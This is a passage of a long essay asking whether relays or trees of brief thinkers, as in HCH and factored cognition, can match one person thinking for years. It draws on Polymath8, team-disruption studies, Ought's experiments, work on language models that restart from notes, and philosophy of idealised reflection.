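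Many comments arrived within a day. After six weeks, dozens of mathematicians exchanging short messages had produced a convincing outline of a new proof, though writing it up took closer to six months. Later projects had mixed results, and several stalled when the first promising ideas failed and people lost interest.

The eighth project allows a closer comparison between individuals and groups. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the field for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70,000,000. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but before Zhang nobody had proved a limit of any size without relying on an unproven conjecture.

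Zhang's method uses sets of k whole numbers that pass a simple test for every prime. For example, 0, 2 and 6 pass, but 0, 2 and 4 fail because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3. Zhang showed that when k is 3,500,000, adding n to every member of such a set gives at least two primes for infinitely many n. These primes are no further apart than the smallest and largest numbers in the set. Other mathematicians could therefore improve his bound either by making the method work for a smaller k or by finding a set of k numbers that lie closer together.

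| Bound | Who reached it | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Zhang | The first proof of any bound |
| 63,374,611 | Mark Lewko | A replacement for one crude estimate |
| 59,470,640 | Scott Morrison | A narrower set, found with a computer |
| About 390,000 | Polymath8 | A smaller k, from improving one function in the method |
| 4,680 | Polymath8 | Many refinements, which reduced k to 632 |
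| 600 | James Maynard | A simpler and stronger method |
| 246 | Polymath8 with Maynard | Larger computations and further refinements |

The group divided the work among five teams. Two worked on different kinds of estimates, a third combined them, a fourth turned the result into a value of k, and a fifth looked for narrow sets. Terence Tao, who led much of the project, compared it to a production line in which each team passed its latest result to the next. For several weeks the bound improved daily. The final paper was 163 pages long, and Tao noted that nobody had needed to absorb all of it at once during the research.

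This is evidence that people can split up advanced mathematics. It also supports the idea that short sessions can be productive, since Tao was attracted by the quick rewards for brief periods of thought, and Maynard found the later work suitable for short bursts while travelling. But the same people kept returning, and they could read everything the others had written and remember what they had already tried. Pace Nielsen recalled waking up one morning and realising that a construction the group was attempting would contradict a known barrier. A copy who had stopped after one day of thinking about the problem wouldn't have had that realisation.

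### Who had the new ideas?

The two biggest new ideas came from people working alone. Zhang found the first by combining and modifying earlier methods, and Maynard found the second. Maynard had looked at related problems as a graduate student, and he avoided the group's direct line of work so as not to compete with it. Like Wiles, he succeeded by returning to his own failed attempt, realising one day that he could now overcome the obstacles that had stopped him several months earlier.

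The group mostly supplied refinements, partly because it had set out to understand Zhang's argument and get the best bound from it. But it also had ideas of its own. In the second phase, participants wanted to know how low the bound could go if a certain unproven conjecture were true. They had proved that Maynard's method couldn't get below 12. After several weeks of small gains, they discovered a trick that enlarged the class of functions they could use, though it required assuming a stronger conjecture. With it they lowered the bound to 8 and later to 6, the lowest that methods of this type can reach.

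Some important contributions came from neither a lone thinker nor a large group. Janos Pintz found a way to remove an error term that had become a problem. Four other mathematicians, who had worked on similar questions, found a simpler way to handle one of the project's estimates. They could do this because they had spent years learning the subject, even if they spent little time on the project.

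Tao independently reached conclusions similar to Maynard's, though without the same numerical results. Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, credits both with the simpler proof. So working in the group didn't prevent Tao from having the new idea, and it may have helped. We can't tell how much of his idea came from the group's work and how much from his own long experience.

### Are small teams more original?

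Instead of comparing a few famous cases, some researchers have looked at millions of publications. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a preprint of a paper that appeared in *Nature* in 2019, studied papers, patents and software. The 2019 version covered more than 65 million of them. To find out whether a paper opened up a new direction or developed an old one, they looked at what later papers cited. The disruption index is

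(F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 120, the score is 40/200, or 0.2. The idea is that people who build on a truly new paper no longer need to cite what came before it.

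Wu and colleagues found that research became less disruptive with each additional team member, although larger teams had slightly more impact. They acknowledged that part of the difference came from the topics and kinds of research that small and large teams choose.

Long reference lists lower a paper's score, which is a serious problem with the measure. Suppose that anyone who cites a paper has a 5% chance of also citing each of its references. If the paper has five references, about 23% of the people who cite it will also cite at least one of them, compared with about 87% if it has 40. The paper with 40 references will look much less disruptive, even if its ideas are just as new.

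Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, show that larger teams cite more references. In a sample of about 47 million papers, they randomly deleted references from the larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors. Disruption, which had fallen with team size, then rose with it. They also proposed a new measure that calculates the disruption index for each reference separately and averages the results. The average score on this measure rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure was also much better at identifying prize-winning and other celebrated papers.

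But Huang and Xie's measure may partly reflect fame. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a paper, and 100 cite one of its references, all of which also cite the paper. The score for that reference is (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8. If a little-known paper is cited by only ten papers, and 100 others cite its reference, the score is 10/110, or about 0.09, even though no paper cites both. Celebrated papers and papers by large teams both tend to have many citations. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding people to a team makes its work more disruptive, and they warn that topics, resources and missing records may explain part of the pattern.

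Both findings are therefore weak evidence, the old one for the lone thinker and the new one for the crowd. In both studies, even the members of the largest teams had years of training and remembered their own work from one day to the next. The data give some evidence about how many people work together, but not about how long each needs to think.

### What history can't tell us

The same limitation applies to Wiles and Maynard. Everyone who has made a breakthrough could remember the previous day's work, so they were all long thinkers by default. We would expect Wiles to have proved his theorem by thinking for eight years whether or not a relay of his copies, each thinking briefly, could also have proved it, so his success alone is no evidence against the relay.

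The details of a case can still be evidence, because they can show what the decisive step relied on. A copy of the thinker could have used anything the thinker had written down, but probably not a half-remembered attempt that nobody would have thought worth recording. Wiles's last step seems closer to relying on that kind of memory, but we know about it mainly from his own recollections. He also never had to write notes for a copy of himself, and he might have written very good ones if he had.

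Independent discoveries show that a breakthrough often doesn't depend on one particular person's history. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Suppose 100 people have the preparation for an idea and each has a 2% chance of finding it in a given year. One of them working alone would need 50 years on average, but there is about a 60% chance that at least two of the 100 would find it within a year. If discovery often works like this, simultaneous discoveries should be common and much of what matters is shared preparation. Copies of one mind would share all their preparation up to the moment of copying, so a group of them might find such an idea quickly.

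The preparation may still need to be long. Maynard and Tao had both spent years on number theory, and they knew the same earlier work. 100 copies of one person would also have less varied ideas than 100 different people.

Mathematicians have sometimes worked in something like a relay, continuing what others began. Generations of them worked on Fermat's Last Theorem over about 350 years. Yutaka Taniyama, who first suggested the link between elliptic curves and modular forms, died in 1958, and others developed his idea from what he had published and told them. Someone who trains for ten years and then works for 30 spends only a quarter of her time catching up, so a relay of such people can continue for centuries. A copy of a trained mathematician can skip the ten years, but she still has to learn what earlier copies discovered. People in the historical relays had decades to learn from their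 predecessors, and nobody has ever had to hand over work on a proof like Wiles's at the end of every day.

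## What has happened when reasoning was split into short pieces?

Researchers have had people hand over their work after minutes or seconds, though on far easier problems than Fermat's Last Theorem. Players taking ten-minute turns in Ought's relay solved 4 of 40 programming puzzles. Ought also ran experiments with trees.

For these, it built a web application called Mosaic. A participant saw one workspace at a time and could either answer its question or create sub-questions, giving each of them part of her remaining time. The software assigned people to workspaces and held a question back until other participants had dealt with its sub-questions.

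Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In most sessions, each person had about 90 seconds per workspace.

The participants finished only a few questions. One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes, but splitting it into a tree of short pieces took at least one to two hours, roughly 12 times as long. If those figures are elapsed time, with several people working at once, the total working time was even higher. Ought thought that the participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but doubted that the sessions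 had reached the hardest part of the problem.

A twelvefold slowdown wouldn't matter to HCH as a definition, because HCH has no deadline and no shortage of copies. The slowdown would matter more if it grew steeply with the difficulty of the question, but these sessions were too similar to show whether it does.

The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters per workspace. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit. They answered the sub-questions that people could obviously have split further, so everyone else could concentrate on those where this was in doubt.

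### From finding answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in small pieces and asked them to judge answers that way instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that producing an answer to any interesting question took an extremely large tree of small pieces. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one (anyone can check a completed Sudoku), and if experts can already produce good answers, nobody needs to reproduce their work piece by piece.

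In the new experiments, a judge had to say what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of the review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge used the same method to decide which expert was being honest. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

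These trees also grew too large. If every judge asks six questions for three levels, there are 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 questions. One real tree ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, without producing an answer to the top question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede everything else, which reduces three levels to three questions.

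Ought had expected good ways of splitting questions to emerge as people played, but many of the tactics they found worked only for album reviews. It concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on the problem, "not intermittent time here and there". This is a problem for factored cognition, because working out how to split the work seemed to need something like one person thinking for a long time. But it doesn't necessarily rule out the approach, because once somebody has found a good method, every copy can start with it. Ought planned to have its own staff devise methods for others to carry out.

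### Judging an argument one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the most careful of these experiments, in which people judged claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that she thought was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. She then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false. In the longer version, several sub-claims supported the main claim, and quotations from the review supported each sub-claim. Another expert chose quotations to undermine each step.

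Each judge saw only one step, not the full review. A judge assessing a sub-claim, for example, saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttal, from a review that could be 5,000 characters long, and gave the probability that the sub-claim was true. Other judges estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming all the sub-claims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

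Ought looked for the rules for combining judgments that would accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. The best rules gave these results:

| What the group had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
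| The claim, sub-claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Somebody who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. So the judges, none of whom knew the review, could tell some good arguments from bad ones, but they still rejected more than half of the true claims. Splitting the argument into more steps made no clear difference.

The figures also make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rules after seeing the data. If a step passes when about three quarters of the judges think it more likely than not, verdicts on the longer arguments are correct only 59% of the time, and 40% of the accepted claims are false. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so small changes in the rule had large effects. Copies of one person would probably disagree less, but they would also share more of their mistakes.

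The individual mistakes are more informative. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers. Elsewhere the review made clear they were older (one had graduated from college), but the evidence was scattered, and nobody could fit it into a 200-character rebuttal. A quotation alone can make a claim look more than 60% likely when a reader of the whole review would give it less than 10%.

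The rule above also rejected true claims in 12 cases. By Ought's count, indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of them. For example, a critic may give the impression that a film is good or original by describing its scenes for two paragraphs, without ever saying so. No single sentence then contains much evidence.

The experiment limited what each judge could read more than how long she could think, and she couldn't ask questions. In HCH, a copy who saw the word "brats" could ask someone to search the review for the characters' ages, so the experiment is a poor guide to whether HCH would make these particular mistakes. It does show what can go wrong when someone decides in advance which few lines a judge will need.

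Ought's report proposed larger trees, written explanations in the rebuttals, and longer texts, but nobody ran the deeper trees it called for. Ought moved from testing factored cognition on people to building software around it. The later posts on its website cover forecasting and then Elicit, an AI assistant that finds and summarises research papers. Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, presents Elicit as an implementation of factored cognition because its designers supervise the steps of its reasoning as well as the result.

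### What does a little more time buy?

None of these experiments measured how much one person's answer improves if she keeps thinking. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues asked the same people for an answer at three different times.

One task was to judge comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. People gave a probability after 15 seconds, and could change it during the next minute and again during the three minutes after that. The other task was to judge whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true. For this task the periods were 30 seconds, 90 seconds and six minutes, and people could search the web. More than 800 people took part.

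Many people started near 50% and became more confident in one direction or the other. Those who were confident at the start rarely changed their minds. The final answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. The researchers concluded that they should have chosen tasks that required more thought.

Some of the comparisons show why extra minutes might not help. One was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Anyone who knows that Moscow has more than ten million people can answer no as soon as they notice that the angle is more than two degrees. Someone who doesn't notice may spend four minutes working out the angle and get the same answer.

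The longest judgments collected for Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* took eight minutes, although the paper's motivating example is a judgment that takes five hours. The results therefore can't show what a person gains between the first hour and the thousandth. For the political statements, they also can't separate the benefit of thinking from the benefit of finding new facts online.

Evans and colleagues tested whether a machine could predict people's slow answers mostly from quick ones, which are much cheaper to collect. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities. On the comparisons, always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138. The lowest error any method achieved was 0.098 with all the slow answers in the training data and 0.112 with 97% of them removed, so about two thirds of the improvement over always predicting 50% remained.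 This is mildly encouraging for predicting long thinking from short examples, but the quick answers took seconds and the slow ones only minutes. Evans and colleagues also considered the data a poor test, partly because they could hardly distinguish differences between people from noise.

### Is it better to see what others have done?

*Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) compared workers who took turns building on each other's work with workers who worked independently. It used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments.

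In one experiment, groups of six people described photographs, either as a relay, in which each person saw the best description so far and could improve it, or as a crowd, in which each person started with an empty text box. Voters chose the better text whenever there were two to compare. Over 30 photographs, other workers rated the relay's final descriptions at 7.9 out of 10 on average and the crowd's at 7.4. The relay's descriptions were also longer, at 336 characters against 241, which was enough to explain the difference in ratings. People in both groups spent the same amount of time on their turns, so building on earlier text let the relay cover more of the picture in that time.

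In another experiment, people invented names for six imaginary companies. Names from the relay were rated slightly higher on average (6.4 against 6.2), and they improved as people saw more examples. But the crowd produced the best name for four of the six companies. Its names varied more, perhaps because people in the relay copied each other. When the first person naming an online chat company used the word "chat" in all five suggestions, the next two people did the same. The three people in the same positions in the crowd used it in only three of their 15 names.

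This could matter a great deal for breakthroughs, where the best idea usually counts for more than the average one. Little and colleagues fitted bell curves to the ratings, with variances of 0.68 for the relay and 0.9 for the crowd. If we take these curves literally, about 16 in 10,000 names from the crowd would score above nine, compared with about eight from the relay. (They warn that bell curves fit badly near the top of a scale that stops at ten.)

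The third task was to read a badly blurred passage. Sixteen people worked on each of 12 passages. The relay got 65% of the words right and the crowd 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. One relay ended with only 30% of the words right, although several people in the crowd had read the same passage almost perfectly. The passage warned a visitor not to touch anything in a house full of old and expensive things. By the eighth turn, people in the relay had turned it into a friendly invitation to ask for anything you need, and the next eight people hardly changed it.

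The relay got stuck because the wrong words made sense together. A newcomer who doubts one word sees that it fits the others, so she would have to doubt several at once to find the right reading. A copy who inherits a coherent but mistaken theory may have the same difficulty. Little and colleagues suggested starting several separate relays and continuing with the best one, which would keep some of the variety of a crowd. HCH could easily do this if someone in it thought of the idea.

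These workers were strangers earning a few cents for about three minutes' work, and Little and colleagues didn't compare them with one person who had their combined time. Other researchers made a similar comparison for a different task, sorting large collections into categories. Crowd workers who spent as little as 20 seconds each produced categories 80–90% as good as experts', using six times as much labour. As with the house hunt, the researchers had decided beforehand how to divide the work.

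### Do organisations show that people split problems badly?

Wentworth argued in 2022 that companies had already given us far more evidence than any experiment could. He made the argument deliberately one-sided, and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. He claimed that anyone who has worked for a while at a company with more than a dozen people knows that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but he thought that those divisions had already been found and that people seldom find good new ones.

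An engineer in the same discussion agreed. In his experience, ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until they all understand much of the project. He thought the project would collapse if 100 people each worked a tenth as long. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and someone who knows only about lasers is unlikely to think of that.

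A commenter objected that successful companies usually have many employees, so dividing the work must be worthwhile. Wentworth replied that 100 people working for a month do 100 times as much work as one person, and each can still take on a large piece. In HCH, by contrast, every piece must be small.

He also argued that some work can't be delegated, however much help is available. In his example, a business owner needs a contract but knows no law. If nobody in her assembly asks who will own the designs when the partnership ends, the contract will look complete to her, because she won't notice that the question is missing unless she knows it matters. She can ask her copies which questions to ask, but then she has to judge whether their list is complete. Telling a real expert from an impressive fraud is difficult for the same reason, since it takes some knowledge of the subject.

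One gap like this may be enough to ruin the result. If a project has 50 parts and people have an independent 95% chance of being able to split each one, they have only about an 8% chance of being able to split them all. The group's prospects are better than this figure suggests, because a part that nobody can split may still be small enough for one copy to do alone, or the group may find a way around it. But Wentworth was discussing proposals to solve AI alignment this way, and he thought such a large problem would contain many parts on which people could fail.

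One defender of HCH replied that the person at the top doesn't have to split the question herself. She could pass it on unchanged to something like a scientific community, where many teams try different approaches, criticise each other, and spend more than 99% of their work on catching mistakes. Wentworth answered that putting the question into words already captures what she wants imperfectly. Software developers often build the wrong thing even after hearing a full explanation of the problem.

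He conceded that a person thinking alone can't see her own blind spots either, but argued that if we simulate her thinking for a long time, we do as well as we would have done anyway. For any other arrangement, he said, we have to ask whether it makes her more likely to miss something. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the answer is always yes. A group that tries ten approaches may notice a question that she would have missed on her own.

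### Would copies do better than employees?

Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, doubted that the failures of organisations are good evidence against it. Economists usually attribute inefficiency in companies and markets to people's differing interests. An employee may exaggerate her contribution, or hide a problem to protect her department. Copies of one person working on her question have much less reason to do this. In the standard economic models, most of the inefficiency disappears if everyone wants the same thing.

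Wentworth thought that the main obstacle was information. He had worked at start-ups where about 20 people mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant said that his housemates trusted each other, but during the pandemic they spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The price ended most of the negotiations, because each person could see from it how much a risk would harm the others. Dai accepted that finding out such things takes work, but pointed out that an endless tree has free labour to do it.

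So shared goals probably help, but they don't give one copy another's knowledge. Wentworth was fairly hopeful about copies of himself. He guessed they would refuse to run a bureaucracy and would instead form small teams, write on forums and offer rewards for solving problems. But he also suspected that most people believe this about themselves and that most of them are wrong. And his copies would work together for long periods, so they wouldn't be thinking briefly.

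Rohin Shah gave two further reasons for hope. A company has to train every employee in its way of working, while the designer of an assembly can develop a procedure once and give it to every copy, which makes much more elaborate procedures practical. The assembly could also be far larger than any company and use methods that no company could. In Ought's description of factored cognition, each person has 15 minutes and 100 assistants, who can have assistants of their own. Two levels of assistants make 10,100 people, while the album-review tree that ran for two months had 22.

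Wentworth replied that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone could defend a failed idea by saying it might work at an enormous size. He has a point, since no feasible experiment could test a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ people. But supporters can still make smaller predictions. If size helps, a tree of 1,000 people should do better than a tree of 100 on the same questions, with the same time per person. Ought hoped to show something similar for depth and found no clear difference between its shallow and deeper arguments, though two levels are too few to test this properly.

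The relay experiment didn't settle the dispute either. Shah and Wentworth had both expected it to go badly, so its failure gives us little reason to prefer one view to the other. Success would have been much more informative. Before anyone played, Shah guessed that one hard puzzle would take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, or over 250 hours of work by 1,500 people. He was more hopeful about easier puzzles, and thought 30-minute turns would have worked much better.

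### Language models that start again from notes

Language models make larger experiments possible because a program can run the same model thousands of times. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and can take only a limited number of them into account at once. If a program restarts the model without the text from an earlier run, the model keeps what it learned in training but loses everything from that run, so a fresh run is rather like a person who thinks only briefly.

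In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, to split up questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded most recently. The system looked up each part on Google, combined the results, and answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as how many cells there are in a tiny frog, the model's breakdown matched a person's only 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak evidence that the approach was promising.

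In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), Aghajohari and colleagues trained a small model to solve competition mathematics problems in chunks of 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, a program deleted the text and restarted the model with the original problem and the last part of what it had written. Through training, the model learned to end each chunk with the information it needed to continue. It could think for 24,000 tokens this way and did at least as well as a model trained to think for that long without a break.

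This is direct evidence that a relay can match one longer run. The notes have a fixed maximum length, so they can't grow until they fill the whole session, as they did in some of Ought's relays. But competition problems have short statements and solutions, and the information needed at any moment may fit on a few pages. Wiles's last step depended on work he had abandoned three years earlier. A program that kept only the most recent pages would have erased that work.

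Meyerson and colleagues took the idea much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each run of the model produced one move, which counted as a vote, and the system repeated the step until one move was three votes ahead. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

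If a single run is wrong once in 1,000 times and wrong runs always agree, the wrong choice gets three votes ahead only about once in a billion moves. The whole solution then has about a 99.9% chance of being right. But the researchers gave the model a strategy in its instructions, so each run only had to apply a known rule to the current position, much like Turing's clerk. The result shows that very short runs can carry out a very long procedure, but it doesn't show whether they could discover one.

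In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide more of how to split the work. They stored a long text outside the model's page and let the model write small programs to search it, cut out parts and send them to fresh runs with questions. This method resembles Ought's pointers, and it allowed the system to handle texts up to about 100 times longer than the model could otherwise read. However, many questions about a long text, such as counting certain entries, divide fairly naturally.

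Whether a group helps can depend on how well the task divides. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single models with several kinds of team on the same tasks, with matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, where members could examine different material at the same time, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single model. On a planning task, where each action changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Messages between members used up part of the budget, and no member could get far ahead of the others.

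*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that many important problems, including some in mathematics, physical simulation and planning, require long chains of dependent steps. It argues that AI systems will need to compute more steps in sequence to solve these problems, because more parallel computation can't make up for too few sequential steps. The argument uses complexity theory and, like the one about P-complete problems, depends on unproven conjectures.

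If they are right, many people working in parallel can't replace one long thinker on such problems, but people working in relay, each continuing from the last one's work, still might. The chunked mathematics model did its 24,000 tokens of thinking in order, with never more than 8,000 in its context at once.

### How far can a model stand in for a person?

Unlike the copies in Yudkowsky's challenge, a language model begins each run with what it has learned from the products of long human thought. We could compare it with a copy of someone who finished her education before she was copied. This comparison is fair for some versions of HCH, but we can't learn from it how the copies would acquire an idea that nobody has had yet.

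Handovers also take a model less time than a person. A model can read several pages of notes in a fraction of a second, while a person with a ten-minute session might spend half of it reading them. But a person learns from her own work, whereas a model's training usually stops before anyone uses it, so an ordinary long run is not much like a person thinking for years. The model can look back at what it has written, but it doesn't gain the kind of practised skill that a radiologist gains from thousands of X-rays. Even if short runs match a long run, the long run may lack the advantage that sceptics attribute to a person who thinks for a long time.

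Researchers could test something closer to the disputed case by training a model only on texts written before some discovery, then comparing many short runs that pass on written notes with a system that keeps learning from its own work. If only the system that kept learning made the discovery, this would suggest that the notes left out something important. The hardest part would be keeping every hint of the discovery out of the training texts.

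## Whose conclusion counts as the person's own?

Suppose Hugh can't decide whether to leave his savings to his family or to strangers who need the money more. After thinking about it for ten years, he would choose the strangers, but an assembly of his copies, each thinking for a day, would choose his family. He can act on only one of these answers, and either could count as what he would conclude on reflection.

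If the question were factual, we wouldn't need to ask whose conclusion it was. If the two disagreed about whether 7 divides 1,001, we could do the division. But on one popular view of ethics, no fact outside Hugh settles what he should care about. On that view, the conclusion he reaches on reflection makes an answer right for him, rather than just helping us find the right answer.

The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that this view has trouble explaining why reflection should be careful. The essayist gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, quotes his comparison with a watch. We keep a watch's battery charged so that it follows the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if Hugh's conclusion makes an answer right for him, we need some other reason to prefer ten years of thought to ten minutes, or one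 mind to many.

### The fully informed self

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in their work on full-information theories, according to which what is good for you is what you would want if you knew all the relevant facts. Rosati (1995) traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick and says John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton later supported it. She calls their theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

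In Brandt's 1979 version, a desire is rational if it would survive the person vividly and repeatedly bringing the relevant information to mind. Railton's 1986 version is based on what a fully informed Hugh would want the actual Hugh to want. Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

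Loeb (1995) argues that these theories appeal partly because they tie a person's good to something that could motivate that person to act. But he objects that if only the science of Hugh's own day counts as relevant, Hugh's good will depend too much on when he lives. If all possible information counts, he may need many lifetimes to learn it.

Lonnie's mistake is easy to correct because he already wants to feel better and is wrong only about how. Hugh may know every fact about his family and the strangers and still be torn. He has to work out what he wants by reflecting, and two ways of reflecting may lead him to different answers.

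### One life after another, or each life afresh

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. Suppose someone wants to know whether she would be better off as a nun or as a surgeon. Written facts may not tell her what either life is like, so her idealised self would have to live both, along with every other life open to her, and then compare them. Sobel considered two ways of doing this.

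In the serial version, she lives one life after another and remembers them all. But part of what a nun's life is like may be never having known another. Someone who arrives at the convent after 40 years as a surgeon and 40 as a gambler will find the silence restful or maddening in a way that a girl from the next village would not. If her memories affect her, she isn't finding out what the nun's life is like. The result may also depend on the order of the lives, and ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

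In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before the next begins. She can live as the nun would, but she knows only one life at a time from experience. If she judges each life as it ends, her verdicts come from people with different outlooks, and the nun and the surgeon may each prefer her own life. If somebody else compares the lives afterwards, that person has only reports, which were assumed to be inadequate. If she gets all her memories back at the end, she needs a point of view that can take them all in.

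The long thinker is much like the serial judge, since what she learned in her second year affects what she makes of an idea in her third. Brief copies are more like the amnesiac. Each copy considers an idea without having seen the other ideas, and whoever combines the copies' answers must rely on what they wrote. The copies are worse off in one way, because each has only minutes or days, while the amnesiac lives each life to the end.

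Gwern's main reply to Sobel is that the argument requires a judge who never makes a mistake, a standard no moral theory can meet. For example, someone might set a bomb to explode if a computer program ever stops, and no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. If we allow the judge to err, both versions become usable again. Gwern also describes a 2006 thesis by Stephen Campbell, which proposes comparing lives in pairs and awarding points, much as people compare ice cream flavours without claiming perfect precision.

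This is a good defence of using either method as a guide. It is less helpful when the judge's verdict is supposed to define the right answer, because then we need a standard other than the verdict for what counts as an error.

### Can anyone take in the whole?

Rosati questioned whether one person could have full information. How a life feels depends on the character of the person living it. A shy woman and a sociable one can attend the same party and experience it differently, so somebody who knew both experiences firsthand would have to be both shy and sociable. An adviser who could take up every such point of view might have no settled character of her own. The shy woman would then have no clear reason to care what this adviser prefers.

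Gwern summarises two replies. Beaulieu argues in a 1997 thesis that a person with enough memory could appreciate points of view that are no longer hers. Most adults can do this to some extent, since they remember what it was like to hate a food they now enjoy. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 thesis, denies that a judge needs to adopt the point of view of a life to assess it, because he doubts that knowing what something is like matters much for evaluating it.

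Tupa's reply helps the assembly, because it means a well-written report could convey most of what matters. Beaulieu's mainly helps the long thinker, who has the memories. If both are wrong and Rosati is right, the long thinker can't take in the whole either, because even if she has read everything, she now sees it all as the person she has become.

Even a judge who understands both lives may have no neutral preference for choosing between them, a problem Krister Bykvist discusses in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. If a nun would prefer to be a nun and a surgeon would prefer to be a surgeon, either preference could break the tie, but somebody has to choose which preference to use. Bykvist argues that if preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us, the two verdicts can contradict each other.

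### What could go wrong in 10,000 years

In Christiano's first precise proposal, in 2012, a computer would simulate one person reflecting for a long time on what an AI system should aim for. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a commenter compared this to kidnapping someone and shutting him in a box for 100 years to answer a moral question. He might become mentally ill after the first ten years, or give a wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment would keep him happier but might distract him or change his values.

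Christiano replied that the real proposal gives the person unlimited computing power, and that one of the first things the person would do is build himself a very pleasant place to work, with a community of simulated people. The commenter still worried that someone who controls his whole environment may start by creating an attractive companion and end by pursuing pleasure and putting off the question forever. Small early choices about the environment could also have large effects later. Another commenter pointed out that the person would have to keep his values from drifting while he organised his new society.

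Value drift can happen even if the person approves of every change. Hugh might start at 0 on a scale where 0 means he cares only about his family and 100 means he cares equally about everyone. If each year he accepts an argument that moves him up five points, he will reach 100 after 20 years without ever objecting, although at the start he would have immediately rejected the values he ends up with. This could be corruption or moral progress. A person who grew up accepting slavery and gradually came to oppose it would also have changed a great deal in small steps.

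Rare accidents also add up over the years, as mistakes do in a long relay. If there is a 1% chance in each decade of a change that Hugh wouldn't have approved of beforehand, his chance of getting through 10,000 years without one is about 1 in 23,000.

The order in which he meets ideas also matters. Suppose that Hugh starts at 50 and reads two books, one arguing for 0 and the other for 100. Each book moves him 30% of the way from where he stands to the view it defends. If he reads the family book first, he goes to 35 and then to 54.5. If he reads it second, he goes to 65 and then to 45.5. The last book wins, and more time doesn't help if he simply keeps rereading them in turn. He ends up swinging between about 41 and 59 for as long as he reads. (If each rereading moved him less than the one before, he could settle down.)

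Two fresh copies would avoid this. One reads the family book and reaches 35, the other reads the second book and reaches 65, and a third copy takes the average, which is 50 in either order. But the third copy hasn't read either book, and someone had to choose averaging as the rule.

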